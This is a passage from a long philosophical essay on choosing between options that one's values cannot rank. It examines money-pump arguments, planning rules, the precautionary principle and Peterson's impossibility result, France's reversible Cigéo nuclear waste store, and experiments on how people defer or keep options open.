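At the third offer, the council would choose protection over the dam. At the second, it is therefore really choosing between the plant and protection, and it would take the plant. At the first, it is choosing between the dam at (9.9, −0.1) and the plant at (9, 0), and the dam is better on every weighting. So it pays the fee, although it could have kept the dam for nothing by refusing all three offers. (This assumes that openness means what an option leaves open once the offers are over.)

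Gustafsson also gives a forcing pump for agents whose preferences are incomplete but not circular. It relies on a principle of precaution that rules out taking a path that might end worse than the alternative and cannot end better. The agent again starts with the dam, and accepting an offer ends the series. The agent can keep the dam for a fee of 0.1, keep it for 0.2, take protection for free, or take protection for 0.1.

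At the last offer, the agent might either pay for protection or keep the dam. Refusing free protection at the third offer would therefore risk paying for it later, with no possible gain, so the agent would accept. At the second offer, it might either pay 0.2 to keep the dam or wait for free protection, since it ranks neither above the other. Refusing the first offer would therefore risk paying 0.2 for the dam instead of 0.1, again with no possible gain, so the agent accepts and pays 0.1 for a dam it already had.

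This argument assumes that both options are permissible at the later choices, but the reversibility rule permits only one. The council would have to choose protection at the last offer, so it takes free protection at the third and refuses to pay for the dam. Gustafsson replies that his argument does not depend on what agents expect to choose, even if they are certain they will follow a tie-breaker. He holds that their certainty cannot make the later choice obligatory, since only the remaining options should matter. This reply works against a tie-breaker that is only a habit. But if the reversibility rule is a requirement of rationality, it already applies to the remaining options, whatever the agent predicted. The rule therefore does better than arbitrary picking against this pump, but worse against the one with the plant.

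### Choosing whole plans

The council could instead consider where each plan ends, choose one, and keep to it. The three paid swaps can leave it with the dam for nothing, protection less 0.1, the plant less 0.2, or the dam less 0.3. The free dam beats the last two, and the rule then selects protection. If the council starts with protection, the same method leads it to refuse every swap and pay nothing. The method also prevents the pump with three offers from working, because the council plans from the start to take protection.

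The council now applies the rule once, to choose between plans, and must ignore it afterwards. When the agency offers the plant in exchange for protection, the council must refuse even though the plant is the more open option. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Gustafsson rejects six versions of it. One requires the agent to act against its own preferences. Another has the agent change its preferences to fit the plan, and he thinks anyone who defends this version concedes that the original preferences were irrational.

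Under the mildest version, the agent should follow its plan unless it prefers not to. This never requires the council to act against its values, since they do not rank the plant against protection. Gustafsson objects that it is hard to see what would be irrational about departing from the plan. The problem is worse for a council that follows the reversibility rule, because the rule gives it a reason to depart. To stick to its earlier plan, the council would have to treat that plan as more important than keeping its options open, even though following a plan means giving up later choices.

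Plans also cover only the choices that an agent foresees. Seamus Bradley considers this objection but gives it little weight, because he doubts that an agent must be consistent over time when it does not know which options will appear.

### Petersen's rule

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, combines planning with memory. The work answers John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, who argue that incomplete preferences lead an agent to follow strategies worse than others it could have chosen. Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, permits a plan if it meets two conditions:

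- The plan is "strongly maximal" among those still available. To find these plans, the agent discards every plan that another beats, and then any that it considers exactly as good as a discarded one.
- No other such plan was better at an earlier point.

Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) proposed strong maximality for agents whose preferences may not be transitive. The council's preferences are transitive, so strong maximality gives the same result as Sen's test.

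Petersen proves that an agent that knows what choices lie ahead and follows this rule never ends up with an outcome worse than another it could have reached. Any plan it accepts at the start remains acceptable as it carries the plan out. The result also holds with chance events if their probabilities do not depend on the agent's plans or if the agent reasons backwards.

Petersen shows that even a short-sighted agent cannot be forced into a sure loss if it applies strong maximality alone. The three swaps do not contradict this, because the circle comes only from the tie-breaker, not from the council's values. The results for chance events also assume that preferences stay the same. A council that waits for its judgement to settle expects its preferences to change, so these results apply to it only if it can treat the right weighting as a fact it will discover.

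Petersen's rule often permits several plans, all of which avoid the sure loss. The council can therefore use openness to choose among them without risking that loss. The reversibility rule is compatible with Petersen's as long as it never allows a plan that Petersen's rule excludes.

Excluding options because of past choices can look like filling in the ranking. Suppose the council exchanges the dam for protection, and engineers invent the plant afterwards. The plant and protection are unranked, but the council must refuse the plant because it has already turned down the dam, which is better than the plant. To an observer, the council seems to prefer protection to the plant. Petersen calls this "trammelling" and proves that it does not happen if the agent discovers further choices but no new outcomes.

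When new outcomes do appear, Petersen proves a limit on how far past choices can restrict the agent. Suppose all the options are sorted into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. However many choices it has made, the agent always remains free to choose between at least as many options as there are classes. In the valley, the dam and the plant form one class and protection forms another, so the council will always be free to choose between the dam and protection when both are available.

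The sorting requires comparability to be transitive, which is a demanding condition. Suppose the council could also leave the valley unprotected and undeveloped, which scores (0, 0). The dam and protection are both better than this option, so it would have to belong to both classes, and the theorem would not apply.

In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that the rule only moves the completion to the start, because the agent picks a plan and from then on behaves as if it had a complete ranking. Petersen replies that the same agent might pick differently if it faced the same choice again, so its behaviour does not reveal a ranking. A council that breaks ties by choosing the option that is easier to undo cannot give this answer, because it would pick protection every time. To show that its ranking has a gap, it would have to say what it would choose if the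 dam became easier to undo.

### Waiting every year

Postponement can produce an unlimited loss even when no agency is collecting fees. The council loses 1 point a year on each scale while it waits. If the council looks only one year ahead, Sen's test keeps Wait on the list and the reversibility rule selects it. A year later, the council cannot recover the lost points, so the options compare exactly as before and it waits again. After ten years, the dam would score (0, −10) and protection (−10, 0).

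A long enough series of waits fails the test even though each year's wait passes it. Even if the council were certain to learn the right weighting after *n* years, it could score at most 7.5 − *n*. When *n* is more than 5, building now and protecting now both score higher than waiting *n* years on every weighting.

A rule against choosing anything worse than an option already turned down does not help. If the council waits a year, a late dam is worse than a prompt dam and late protection is worse than prompt protection, so the rule would forbid both. The council could not build even if the year's evidence had settled the question in the dam's favour.

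Foresight does help. Suppose the council knows that its values will never settle, and that when it stops waiting it will choose protection as the more open option. Waiting then only delays protecting the valley, which is worse than protecting it now. If the council would never stop waiting, both immediate choices are better than waiting. Wait is not eligible in either case, so the rule no longer selects it.

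Gustafsson makes a similar argument about an infinite series of offers. An exploiter gives the agent a little more money each round, but takes it all back and more if the agent never stops. An agent that looks ahead cannot be required to accept every offer, because it would see at the first one that accepting them all leads to a loss. It still has to stop somewhere, though stopping one round later would always pay more. Gustafsson tentatively suggests refusing from the start, because any later stopping point would be arbitrary. This seems too strict, since an agent that stops arbitrarily after ten rounds is richer than one that never begins. The council's position is easier because each extra year brings some loss.

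### A deadline, a budget or the prospect of learning

A council that keeps postponing could set itself a deadline. To choose one, it has to compare what it would lose by delaying with the most it could gain by choosing later. The calculation above rules out waiting more than five years without ranking jobs against wilderness, but it does not help the council choose between one year and five. When the deadline arrives, waiting another year will still keep the most options open, so the council has to override the rule and faces the same difficulty as an agent keeping to a plan. An external deadline, such as the date a permit expires, avoids this because the council cannot wait any longer once it arrives.

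A budget limits the total loss from delay instead of its length. It works better than a deadline when some years of delay do more harm than others, but the council has to compare losses of different kinds. A delay that loses 2 points on livelihoods and nothing on wilderness is an overall loss of 0.5 when *w* is 0.25 and 1.5 when *w* is 0.75, so a single budget would need a settled weight, which the council lacks. Separate budgets for livelihoods and wilderness avoid this, although the council still has to decide how much loss to risk on each. Like a self-imposed deadline, a budget makes the decision depend on the past, even though the prospects for another year may be just as good after the budget runs out as before.

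The council could also consider only the future and defer just as long as it expects to learn something that might change its choice. On the earlier figures, a year's wait is worthwhile if the council's judgement has more than a 40% chance of settling, and that chance should fall when a year passes without an answer. Suppose the council thinks the gap has a 60% chance of being resolvable and, if it is resolvable, an 80% chance of being resolved each year. The chance of an answer in the first year is 48%, so the council should wait. If no answer comes, the chance that the gap is resolvable falls to about 23%, and the chance of an answer in the second year to about 18%. The council should then choose.

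This remedy requires the most difficult comparisons, because the council has to estimate how likely it is to make up its mind and compare a gain on one weighting with a loss on another. It also gives the reversibility rule a smaller role, because the prospect of learning determines whether the council waits. Openness matters only once the council stops waiting and must choose between the dam and protection.

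## Precaution in philosophy, law and policy

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under this principle, a government may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage".

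The words "serious or irreversible damage" set a threshold, without which the principle would cover every uncertain harm, however slight. Either feature is enough. An oil spill that would ruin a fishery for ten years meets the threshold even if the fish would return, and so does the loss of a species that hardly anyone would miss. A serious harm qualifies whether or not people can undo it, so irreversibility gets no extra weight.

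Principle 15 rules out one excuse for inaction but requires no particular action. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts it with the stronger Wingspread statement of 1998. Under that statement, people should take precautions even before scientists have fully established cause and effect, and whoever proposes an activity bears the burden of proof.

Suppose biologists suspect, but have not shown, that the dam would wipe out a fish found only in this valley. Under Principle 15, the council could not use this uncertainty as a reason to delay a cheap fish ladder. But even if the biologists became certain, the council still could not rank jobs against wilderness, because the principle deals with doubt about facts and the council lacks a ranking because of its values. Applying the principle's term "cost-effective" may also require a value judgment. If the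 term means only the cheapest way to reach a goal, the council can identify such a measure without weighing jobs against fish, but if it means that the measure must be worth its cost, the council needs the ranking it lacks.

### Preventing harm and keeping options open

Preventing harm and keeping options open often require the same choice. If the council leaves the valley alone, the fish survive and a later council can still build. The two aims conflict when something dangerous is also useful.

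Suppose a laboratory holds the last samples of a deadly virus. Destroying them would remove any risk of an escape, but nobody could ever study them again. If the laboratory keeps them, it can still destroy them next year, but the virus might escape in the meantime. Someone who puts preventing harm first would destroy the samples, while someone who cannot rank safety against research and follows the reversibility rule would keep them. A defender of the rule might reply that an escape would be irreversible too. But if the chance of an escape is one in ten thousand a year, keeping the samples will almost certainly leave both options open next year, while destroying them leaves only one.

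Precautions can also remove options when their costs cannot be recovered, so Ha-Duong (1998), in *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices*, weighs environmental irreversibility against "investment irreversibility".

### Aldred on uncertainty and incommensurability

The economist Jonathan Aldred (2012), in *Climate change uncertainty, irreversibility and the precautionary principle*, looks for a defence of precaution that does not depend on option value. He argues that the option-value defence misrepresents both uncertainty and irreversibility. Both complaints could apply to the formula for quasi-option value, E[max] − max E. The formula takes averages, which require probabilities, but Aldred is concerned with "Keynesian" uncertainty, where nobody has a sound basis for assigning them. The formula also puts permanent losses on the same scale as every gain. Aldred instead interprets irreversibility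 in terms of incommensurability. On this reading, an extinction is irreversible because people cannot measure the loss against gains in jobs or money.

Wasted precautions look less serious under Aldred's definition of irreversibility than they do in economic models. A government that builds unnecessary flood barriers cannot recover the money, but it can compare that loss with other gains, so the loss is not irreversible in Aldred's sense.

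However, the reversibility rule cannot break ties on this reading, because an incommensurable loss, like uniqueness, is often the reason the options were unranked.

Aldred (2013), in *Justifying precautionary policies*, argues that uncertainty and incommensurability can together justify precaution, and that the more there is of one, the less a government needs of the other. As a simple illustration, let *p* be the chance that the dam wipes out the fish, and suppose the council regards that loss as *m* times as bad as the new jobs are good. Abandoning the dam is then better if *p* × *m* is more than 1.

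- If biologists know that *p* is 0.1, the council's values must allow an *m* above 10 before any permissible view favours precaution.
- If they know only that *p* is between 0.01 and 0.5, an *m* just above 2 is enough.

But at *p* = 0.01, the dam is still better unless *m* is above 100. Greater uncertainty makes both abandoning the dam and building it easier to defend, so this calculation shows only that precaution is permissible. To show that the council should prefer precaution, Aldred needs a further reason to favour it when both courses are defensible. He may find one in political philosophy, which he draws on as well as decision theory. The reversibility rule is another possible reason.

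### Peterson's impossibility result

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006) that nobody can consistently use precaution as a rule for choosing what to do. He divides outcomes into fatal and nonfatal, where "fatal" covers anything bad enough to call for precaution. His stronger theorem shows that four conditions cannot all hold. In the wording that Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, quotes, they amount to this:

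1. **Precaution.** If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, the agent should prefer the other act. This applies only if the fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
2. **Archimedes.** If a nonfatal outcome becomes more likely relative to a better nonfatal one, some non-negligible fall in the likelihood of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
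3. **Dominance.** If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, the agent does not prefer the other.
4. **Total order.** The agent can rank all acts, and the ranking is transitive.

The conflict is mainly between Precaution and Archimedes. Suppose a farmer can use a strong or a weak pesticide, and either might kill people. (Peterson uses only comparisons of likelihood, but percentages are easier to follow.)

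| Outcome | Strong pesticide | Weak pesticide |
|---|---|---|
| Crops improve | 80% | 60% |
| Crops do not improve | 18% | 39% |
| People die | 2% | 1% |

The weak pesticide makes a good harvest less likely but halves the risk of deaths, from 2% to 1%. Under the Archimedes condition, some exchange of this kind leaves the farmer indifferent between the two pesticides. Suppose this exchange does. If 2% is "sufficiently more likely" than 1%, the farmer must also prefer the weak pesticide, which is a contradiction because nobody can prefer one thing to another and be indifferent between them. Peterson concludes that precaution can guide what people believe or how they make decisions, but not which act they choose.

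Boyer-Kassem accepts Peterson's logic but rejects his premises, mainly Archimedes. People who believe in precaution think some outcomes are so bad that no benefit can compensate for them. Boyer-Kassem adds that these outcomes, such as deaths and extinctions, are typically irreversible. He describes them as incommensurable with nonfatal outcomes. Believers in precaution therefore already reject Archimedes, so the theorem does not show that they contradict themselves. Boyer-Kassem also thinks it unfair to balance an economic gain in one place against lives lost in another.

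"Incommensurable" has a stronger meaning here than in the valley example. If no harvest could compensate for a death, the farmer has a ranking that always puts fewer deaths first. Someone with a real gap in their values would rank neither pesticide above the other. The reversibility rule is meant for that person and doesn't help a farmer who always puts lives first.

Boyer-Kassem also objects to how Peterson describes the choice. Some of the most important cases for precaution involve harms that nobody had listed beforehand, such as the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer. Peterson's version of precaution can also give different advice when the same options are described differently. In Boyer-Kassem's example, a team can repair a leaking nuclear plant in two ways. For illustration, suppose one repair has a 10% chance of killing the team by a single route, and the other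 could kill them by five separate routes, each with a 5% chance. Peterson's condition compares only the likeliest fatal possibility for each repair, 10% with 5%, and so favours the repair whose total risk is 25%. If the five routes are counted as one, it favours the repair with the 10% risk.

Peterson's *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017) defended his conclusion. Boyer-Kassem's second reply, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017), noted that Peterson now accepted that the intuition behind Archimedes conflicts with precaution. In Boyer-Kassem's reading, the theorem only shows where precaution differs from cost–benefit analysis, and people choose between the two according to how they value different outcomes. He also doubted that anyone could extend the theorem to incomparable outcomes.

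### Extending the result to incomparable options

Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, provides such an extension. Instead of assuming that an agent has a preference between every two acts, Stewart asks only which acts are acceptable when the agent chooses from a given set. An act may be acceptable because it is best, because it ties with another, or because the agent cannot rank it against the alternatives. Stewart then proves that two conditions are inconsistent:

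- Suppose each of two acts has exactly one catastrophic outcome, neither catastrophe is more acceptable than the other, and neither is negligibly unlikely. If one act is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe, it is not acceptable.
- There is at least one pair of acts, with the same possible outcomes and only one catastrophe among them, where the act that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe *is* acceptable. (None of the outcomes is negligibly unlikely.)

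The contradiction follows immediately, and the proof uses neither Dominance nor Total order. The proof also shows why incomparability does not help precaution. A farmer who cannot rank harvests against lives may use either pesticide, but precaution forbids the strong one. Gaps in a ranking tend to make more acts acceptable, so a conflict with a strict prohibition becomes more likely.

Even so, the theorem comes close to a conflict between never making an exchange of this kind and making it at least once. A farmer who would refuse every such exchange is consistent, so Boyer-Kassem's interpretation is still tenable. Stewart gives a clearer idea of what that farmer must give up. The farmer would have to refuse the strong pesticide even if it raised the chance of a good harvest from 60% to 97% and the risk of deaths from 1% to 2%.

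Stewart's version of precaution also leads to a sensible choice about the leaking plant. It adds together the risks from all the ways a repair could kill the team, so it rules out the repair with the 25% risk. But if the five ways led to different catastrophes, it would provide no guidance.

Stewart also extends Peterson's other theorem, which uses a stricter version of precaution. Under that version, two acts with the same chance of catastrophe must be equally acceptable. Suppose two dam designs each have a 2% chance of bursting. A burst usually floods one village with the first design and two with the second. Almost anyone would choose the first, but the stricter version gives no reason to. Stewart notes that a defender of precaution may drop this requirement, so the result is less damaging than the one about trade-offs.

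### Precaution as a second step

Stewart suggests that precaution and trade-offs conflict because people apply them at the same time, and considers applying trade-offs first and precaution second. The result, which Stewart calls E + Γ, is Levi's two-stage procedure with security as the second criterion. If the strong pesticide has the higher expected value on every permissible distribution, the farmer uses it. The farmer considers precaution only if the option with the highest expected value depends on the distribution.

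The philosopher Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse Stewart's order, so that the agent avoids catastrophe first and maximises expected utility second. This may suit people who think precaution should never give way to other benefits, but it leaves little room for the trade-offs that Stewart's allows.

E + Γ has the same structure as the reversibility rule in its tie-breaking form. Stewart mentions that a precautionary condition could replace security at the second stage, so there seems to be no structural reason why openness could not. But security and openness can favour different options. If the council has to choose between the removable plant at (9, 0) and Protect at (0, 10), the plant's lowest score across the permissible weightings is 2.25 and Protect's is 2.5. A council that breaks the tie by security therefore protects the valley, while one that breaks it by openness builds the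 plant.

A small improvement to an option can also change the choice under one criterion but not the other. Build and Protect both have a lowest score of 2.5, so security does not separate them. If Build's livelihood score rose from 10 to 10.1, its lowest score would rise to 2.525, and a council following E + Γ would have to build the dam. The improvement would make no difference under the reversibility rule, because the dam would be no easier to undo.

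Stewart acknowledges that some people will object to any strict order of steps. They may think that a very large gain in security is worth a small loss elsewhere, and vice versa. The same objection applies to the reversibility rule, as in the earlier example of the plant scoring (9.9, 0).

### Technologies that are easy to correct

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argues that people can easily change a new technology but cannot yet foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. He therefore advises decision-makers to favour technologies that let people find mistakes early and correct them quickly and cheaply.

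The measures of openness considered so far count only what an agent could do later. It is useful to also consider how early the agent would find a mistake. A contractor can dismantle the removable plant in a season, but if its damage to the river takes twenty years to show, the council will probably keep it running for twenty years.

Collingridge's advice applies whether or not values rank the options, so it resembles the third form of the rule, in which flexibility has a weight of its own. It therefore faces the objection that keeping every option open is absurd. A town could keep the option of building houses, a school or a park on an empty field forever by never building anything there. But an option is useful only if somebody might eventually take it, and taking it usually closes others. Some technologies are also valuable because people don't expect them to change. Railways work better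 when every line uses the same gauge, and a company would be reluctant to buy trains if the gauge might change next year.

The objection defeats a rule to keep as many options open as possible in every choice. It is much weaker against Collingridge's advice if ease of correction is one merit among several, although someone then has to decide how much weight to give it. It is weaker still against the tie-breaker, under which a town that thinks houses are better than an empty field will build them, however many options the field would leave open.

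### Reversible storage of nuclear waste

French law requires deep storage of the country's most radioactive waste to be reversible. The planned store, Cigéo, would be about 500 metres underground near Bure, in eastern France. It would hold about 83,000 cubic metres of waste that will remain hazardous for several hundred thousand years, according to nuclear-news' *Cigéo Nuclear Waste Project Receives Favorable Opinion With Two Reservations* (2026).

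A 2016 law, in the text adopted by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, defines reversibility as the capacity of successive generations either to continue building and operating the store in stages or to reassess earlier choices and change how they manage the waste. Gradual construction, an adaptable design and flexible operation are meant to let later generations use new technology and adjust to changes in the amount and kind of waste. In 2006 parliament set the required period of reversibility at 100 years, as nuclear-news' *Cigéo* (2026) reports. That is less than a thousandth of the time the waste will be dangerous.

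To measure openness, the council in the valley had to name an agent, a period and a cost limit. French law names the agent and the period, but its definition of reversibility sets no cost limit, so a nuclear waste store might count as reversible even if changing course would cost more than any government would pay. In a public debate on nuclear waste, a group at the Université de Pau et des Pays de l'Adour (2026) argued that judges may have no objective criteria for deciding whether a store is reversible, which would make the requirement almost impossible to enforce in court.

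A reversibility requirement also needs to specify what later generations must be able to reverse. ANCCLI (2017), the national association of local information committees at nuclear sites, treats reversible decisions and retrievable waste packages as separate principles, both of which France accepts. A government that stops digging new tunnels reverses a decision, but it must still bring the containers back up to recover the waste. The physicist Bernard Laponche (2024) links the two more closely in *CIGEO REVERSIBILITÉ ET RÉCUPÉRABILITÉ*, taking the ability to go back on the choice of deep storage to include the ability to recover the waste.

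Like the laboratory with the virus, France has to balance safety against later choice. The Conseil constitutionnel (2023), which reviews whether laws are constitutional, counted reversibility among the guarantees that protect future generations. It also noted that the search for a permanently safe solution must prevent or limit the burdens on those generations. Keeping the store open would leave them more choices than sealing it, but also more maintenance work.

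The official figures don't show how much reversibility adds to the cost of the Cigéo project. A ministerial order of March 2026 put the cost of the whole store at €33.36 billion before tax, compared with €25 billion in 2016. EDF's *Ministerial order assessing the industrial reference cost of the Cigéo project* (2026) explains that three nuclear operators, EDF, CEA and Orano, will pay. Working out the cost of reversibility would also require an estimate for the same store without it.

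Andra, the national agency for radioactive waste, applied for permission to create the store in January 2023. A public inquiry ran from May to July 2026, and in August its commissioners gave a favourable opinion with two reservations. They wanted parliament to supervise the pilot phase more closely, and they asked for changes concerning the regular reviews of reversibility. They thought Andra could resolve the remaining uncertainties during the pilot phase, which suggests they expect the country to learn by building. Yaktu's *Cigéo reçoit un avis favorable, mais pas encore l'autorisation de création* (2026) stresses that the opinion is not an authorisation, and in September the government had not yet decided. If it approves the store, the first waste should arrive in 2050. Finland is further ahead. On 22 October 2026 its authorities licensed a deep store to operate, which Andra's *Finlande*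 (2026) describes as a world first.

The French law is good evidence that a legislature can make reversibility a requirement with a definition, a period and regular reviews. We don't yet know whether the requirement works, because the store does not exist and nobody has tried to reverse anything. The law is also weak evidence for using reversibility as a tie-breaker, because parliament chose deep storage and made reversibility a condition of it. If parliament had used reversibility to choose between the options, it would probably have kept the waste at the surface, where later generations could reach it most easily.

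## Experiments on how people keep options open

Psychologists and economists have studied how people decide whether to keep a choice open, mostly using small sums of money, consumer goods or imaginary purchases. They have looked at whether people will pay to postpone a choice they find hard, whether they pay too much, and whether they are happier with a choice they can reverse.

### Paying to wait a week

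A forced choice between two options looks like a preference even if the person cannot rank them. Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, therefore let people postpone choosing between a sure gain and a lottery with two equally likely prizes. People could commit to one option immediately and receive slightly more money, or wait and choose at a second session a week later.

Suppose the options are £9 for certain or a coin toss that pays £4 or £16. Someone who values them exactly equally should commit, because a few extra pence for committing makes either one better than waiting. Someone who waits anyway seems to want the extra week. Danan and Ziegelmeyer concluded that people's preferences were "significantly incomplete". Their earlier paper, *Are preferences incomplete?* (2004), reports that two-thirds of the people whose choices fitted the underlying theory had some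 gaps in their preferences, and that the average measure of incompleteness was about 17%. The share among all participants may have been different.

Cettolin and Riedl (2015) point out in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* that this interpretation depends on an assumed link between incomplete preferences and the wish for flexibility. People with a complete ranking may also pay to choose later, as in Kreps's model. In *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences*, Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde designed an experiment to test whether people's wish for flexibility depends on when the incomparability is resolved, as their theory implies.

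In a test that did not involve waiting, Cettolin and Riedl had people choose between two urns 21 times. Each time, they could win €15 if a ball of their colour came out of the urn they picked. The first urn had a known mix of red and black balls, which changed by five balls from one choice to the next. The second always held the same 100 balls, in unknown proportions. People could also leave the choice to a fair random device. Someone with a single estimate for the second urn, such as 45 red balls, should find the urns equally good at most once, when the first urn also has 45.

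About half the participants used the random device more than once. When a sure payment replaced the second urn, hardly anyone used it more than once, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. However, the button for the random device was labelled "I am indifferent between the two urns", which does not describe someone who cannot rank them.

Some people in experiments were willing to leave a hard choice to chance, which is one of the main alternatives to the reversibility rule, but some of them may simply have liked randomising. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) describes a follow-up by Cettolin and Riedl. Of the people who repeatedly used a randomising device, half would never pay a small amount for it and about a third always would. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) used a new method to separate the motives for randomising.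 They found that even flexible models of complete preferences often could not explain people's choices, and they attribute deliberate randomising to a mixture of indifference, hedging and incomplete preferences.

### Forced and unforced choices

Costa-Gomes and colleagues ran two experiments at the University of St Andrews, using five headsets with similar prices but different features. Participants saw all 26 possible menus of two or more headsets. One group had to choose a headset from each menu, while the other could also answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the experimenters drew one menu at random for each person, who then made a final choice from it. One person in four received the headset they chose. If they had deferred at that menu, they lost £1 in the first experiment or 50p in the second. Changing an earlier choice cost more, at £4 or £6.

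The analysis covers 282 people, of whom 154 could defer and the rest had to choose. About 35% of those who could defer did so at least once, and those who did deferred at about 12 menus on average. Costa-Gomes and colleagues checked whether people contradicted themselves, for example by choosing headset A when B was available and later choosing B when A was available. In the group that had to choose, 57% never did this, compared with 71% in the group that could defer. If deferral made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. Neither experiment gives a clear result by itself, and a further experiment with lotteries found no significant overall difference.

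People who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves, so Costa-Gomes and colleagues estimated how often someone choosing at random from the same menus would look consistent. The rate was almost zero for people who had to choose and about 10% for people who could defer. Subtracting these rates reduces the gap in consistency between the two groups from 14 percentage points to about 4.

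Being able to defer seems to help mainly indecisive people. Participants filled in a questionnaire with statements such as "I delay deciding". Among the most indecisive third, 47% were consistent when they had to choose and 78% when they could defer. Among the most decisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%. Participants answered the questionnaire at the end of the session, so the experiment may have influenced their answers.

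Deferring also has a drawback, because people may learn what they prefer by choosing. Among people who had to choose, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu, while those who could defer showed no clear improvement. But being able to defer does not always prevent this learning. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) gave 308 people the same choices between lotteries several times and let them defer at a cost, and the participants' choices still became more consistent in later rounds.

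### Indecision, unattractive options and overload

The reversibility rule applies only when an agent cannot rank the options, but people also decline to choose for other reasons. Gerasimou (2016) separates three causes in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*. A person may be unable to compare the options, may think none is good enough, or may have too many to consider. Gerasimou illustrates indecision with a story about Thomas Schelling, who found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop, could not decide between them and bought neither. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one there.

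An observer can distinguish the three causes by changing the menu:

| Cause of deferral | Person sees one option alone | Someone removes options from a declined menu | Someone adds a clearly better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indecision | Takes it | May now choose | Takes the new option |
| Unattractive options | May refuse it | Still declines | Takes the new option if it is good enough |
| Overload | Takes it | May now choose | Still declines |

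In Gerasimou's model of indecision, a person chooses an option only if it is at least as good as every other available option. This is stricter than Sen's test. A council that followed the model would adopt neither Build nor Protect, because neither is at least as good as the other. It would be safe from money pumps that depend on swapping unranked options, but it might never do anything about the valley.

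Indecision and overload can sometimes produce the same pattern of choices. For example, either could explain why somebody accepts any option offered alone, chooses A over B and C over D, and declines to choose from every other menu. Gerasimou (2026), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, proposes an experimental method that also distinguishes indecision from indifference.

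In the headset experiments, people were no more likely to defer when a menu was longer. This is evidence against choice overload as the reason for deferring, at least for menus of up to five options. The indecision model fitted better than a complete ranking for 81% of the people who deferred, although it fitted perfectly for only 30%. One person chose each of V and Z over both W and Y, but would not choose between V and Z.

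In the first experiment, 58 people, more than a third of those who could defer, did so at one or more menus with only one headset, where waiting could not change the outcome. Difficulty ranking two headsets cannot explain these deferrals. These people may have misunderstood the task or disliked committing to anything. Deferring once also had an expected cost of less than a penny, because people paid only if the experimenters drew that menu and they won a headset. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded the 58 people from the main analysis but report that the results also hold with them included.

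### Doors that disappear

Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely tested whether people keep options open even when doing so lowers their earnings in *Keeping Doors Open* (2004). In their computer game, players had a fixed number of clicks and could earn money by clicking inside rooms behind three doors. Moving to another room used up a click. In one version, a door shrank each time the player clicked elsewhere, and eventually it vanished. Players in this version switched rooms more often to keep the doors open, and they earned less as a result.

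Across four experiments, players tended to keep options open even when they knew more about the payoffs, had more practice or could see the costs more clearly. In the last experiment, players could bring back a door that had vanished, so losing it hardly reduced their flexibility, but they still tried to keep it. Shin and Ariely took this as initial evidence that people dislike losing options more than they want flexibility.

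The game is more relevant to the form of the reversibility rule that gives flexibility a weight in every decision, because people may set that weight too high. It does not directly test the rule as a tie-breaker. The rooms paid money, so players could compare them, and a tie-breaking rule would not require them to sacrifice earnings to save a door.

People can also pay for flexibility sensibly. In *Preference for flexibility and random choice*, people chose between work contracts that allowed different levels of effort, and 48% showed a strict preference for flexibility. Those willing to pay for an option in their contract were more likely to use it. Adding chance to the contracts increased demand for flexibility, as one would expect if people wanted to respond to events.

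### Deferring because a decision matters

*Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, 2015) reports seven online experiments with 2,640 people in the United States. Participants read about a hypothetical decision with high or low stakes and could choose immediately or defer.

| Decision | High-stakes version | Share deferring | Low-stakes version | Share deferring |
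|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement plan | Affects 80% of retirement income | 87% | Affects 3% | 69% |
| Retirement plan they can leave at any time | Affects 80% of retirement income | 79% | Affects 3% | 65% |
| Laptop | No returns | 33% | Six-month trial | 21% |
| Career course | Large effect on career | 25% | Small effect | 13% |
| Flat | Two-year let | 66% | Two-month let | 49% |
| Flat, with a more expensive second option | Two-year let | 69% | Two-month let | 54% |
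| Flat, with one option better in every way | Two-year let | 46% | Two-month let | 40% |

The difference in the last row could easily be due to chance. In the other six experiments, people deferred more when the stakes were higher.

The second experiment is the most relevant to the reversibility rule. People could switch plans or quit at any time, so joining kept every option open, while waiting meant saving less. The rule gives no reason to wait, yet most people in both versions put off joining. They may have assumed that waiting was the cautious choice without checking whether it kept more options open.

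Only the career-course experiment was designed so that waiting had no material benefit. Participants knew that no more information was coming and that the courses would start on the same date whenever they enrolled. Some would lose a $20 discount by waiting a month. Of the 81 who faced both this loss and a large effect on their careers, 18 would still have waited. Waiting could still be reasonable, because a month's thought might help someone decide between the courses even without new facts. The discount was imaginary, though, and people may give up imaginary money more readily than real money.

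The flat experiments also complicate Schelling's story. In the first, 68% of people deferred when they saw one flat, but only 47% did when they also saw a second, which was slightly better located and more expensive. If indecision were the main cause of deferral, adding a second option should have made it more common. Gerasimou's account of unattractive options fits better, since some people who thought the first flat wasn't good enough may have liked the second.

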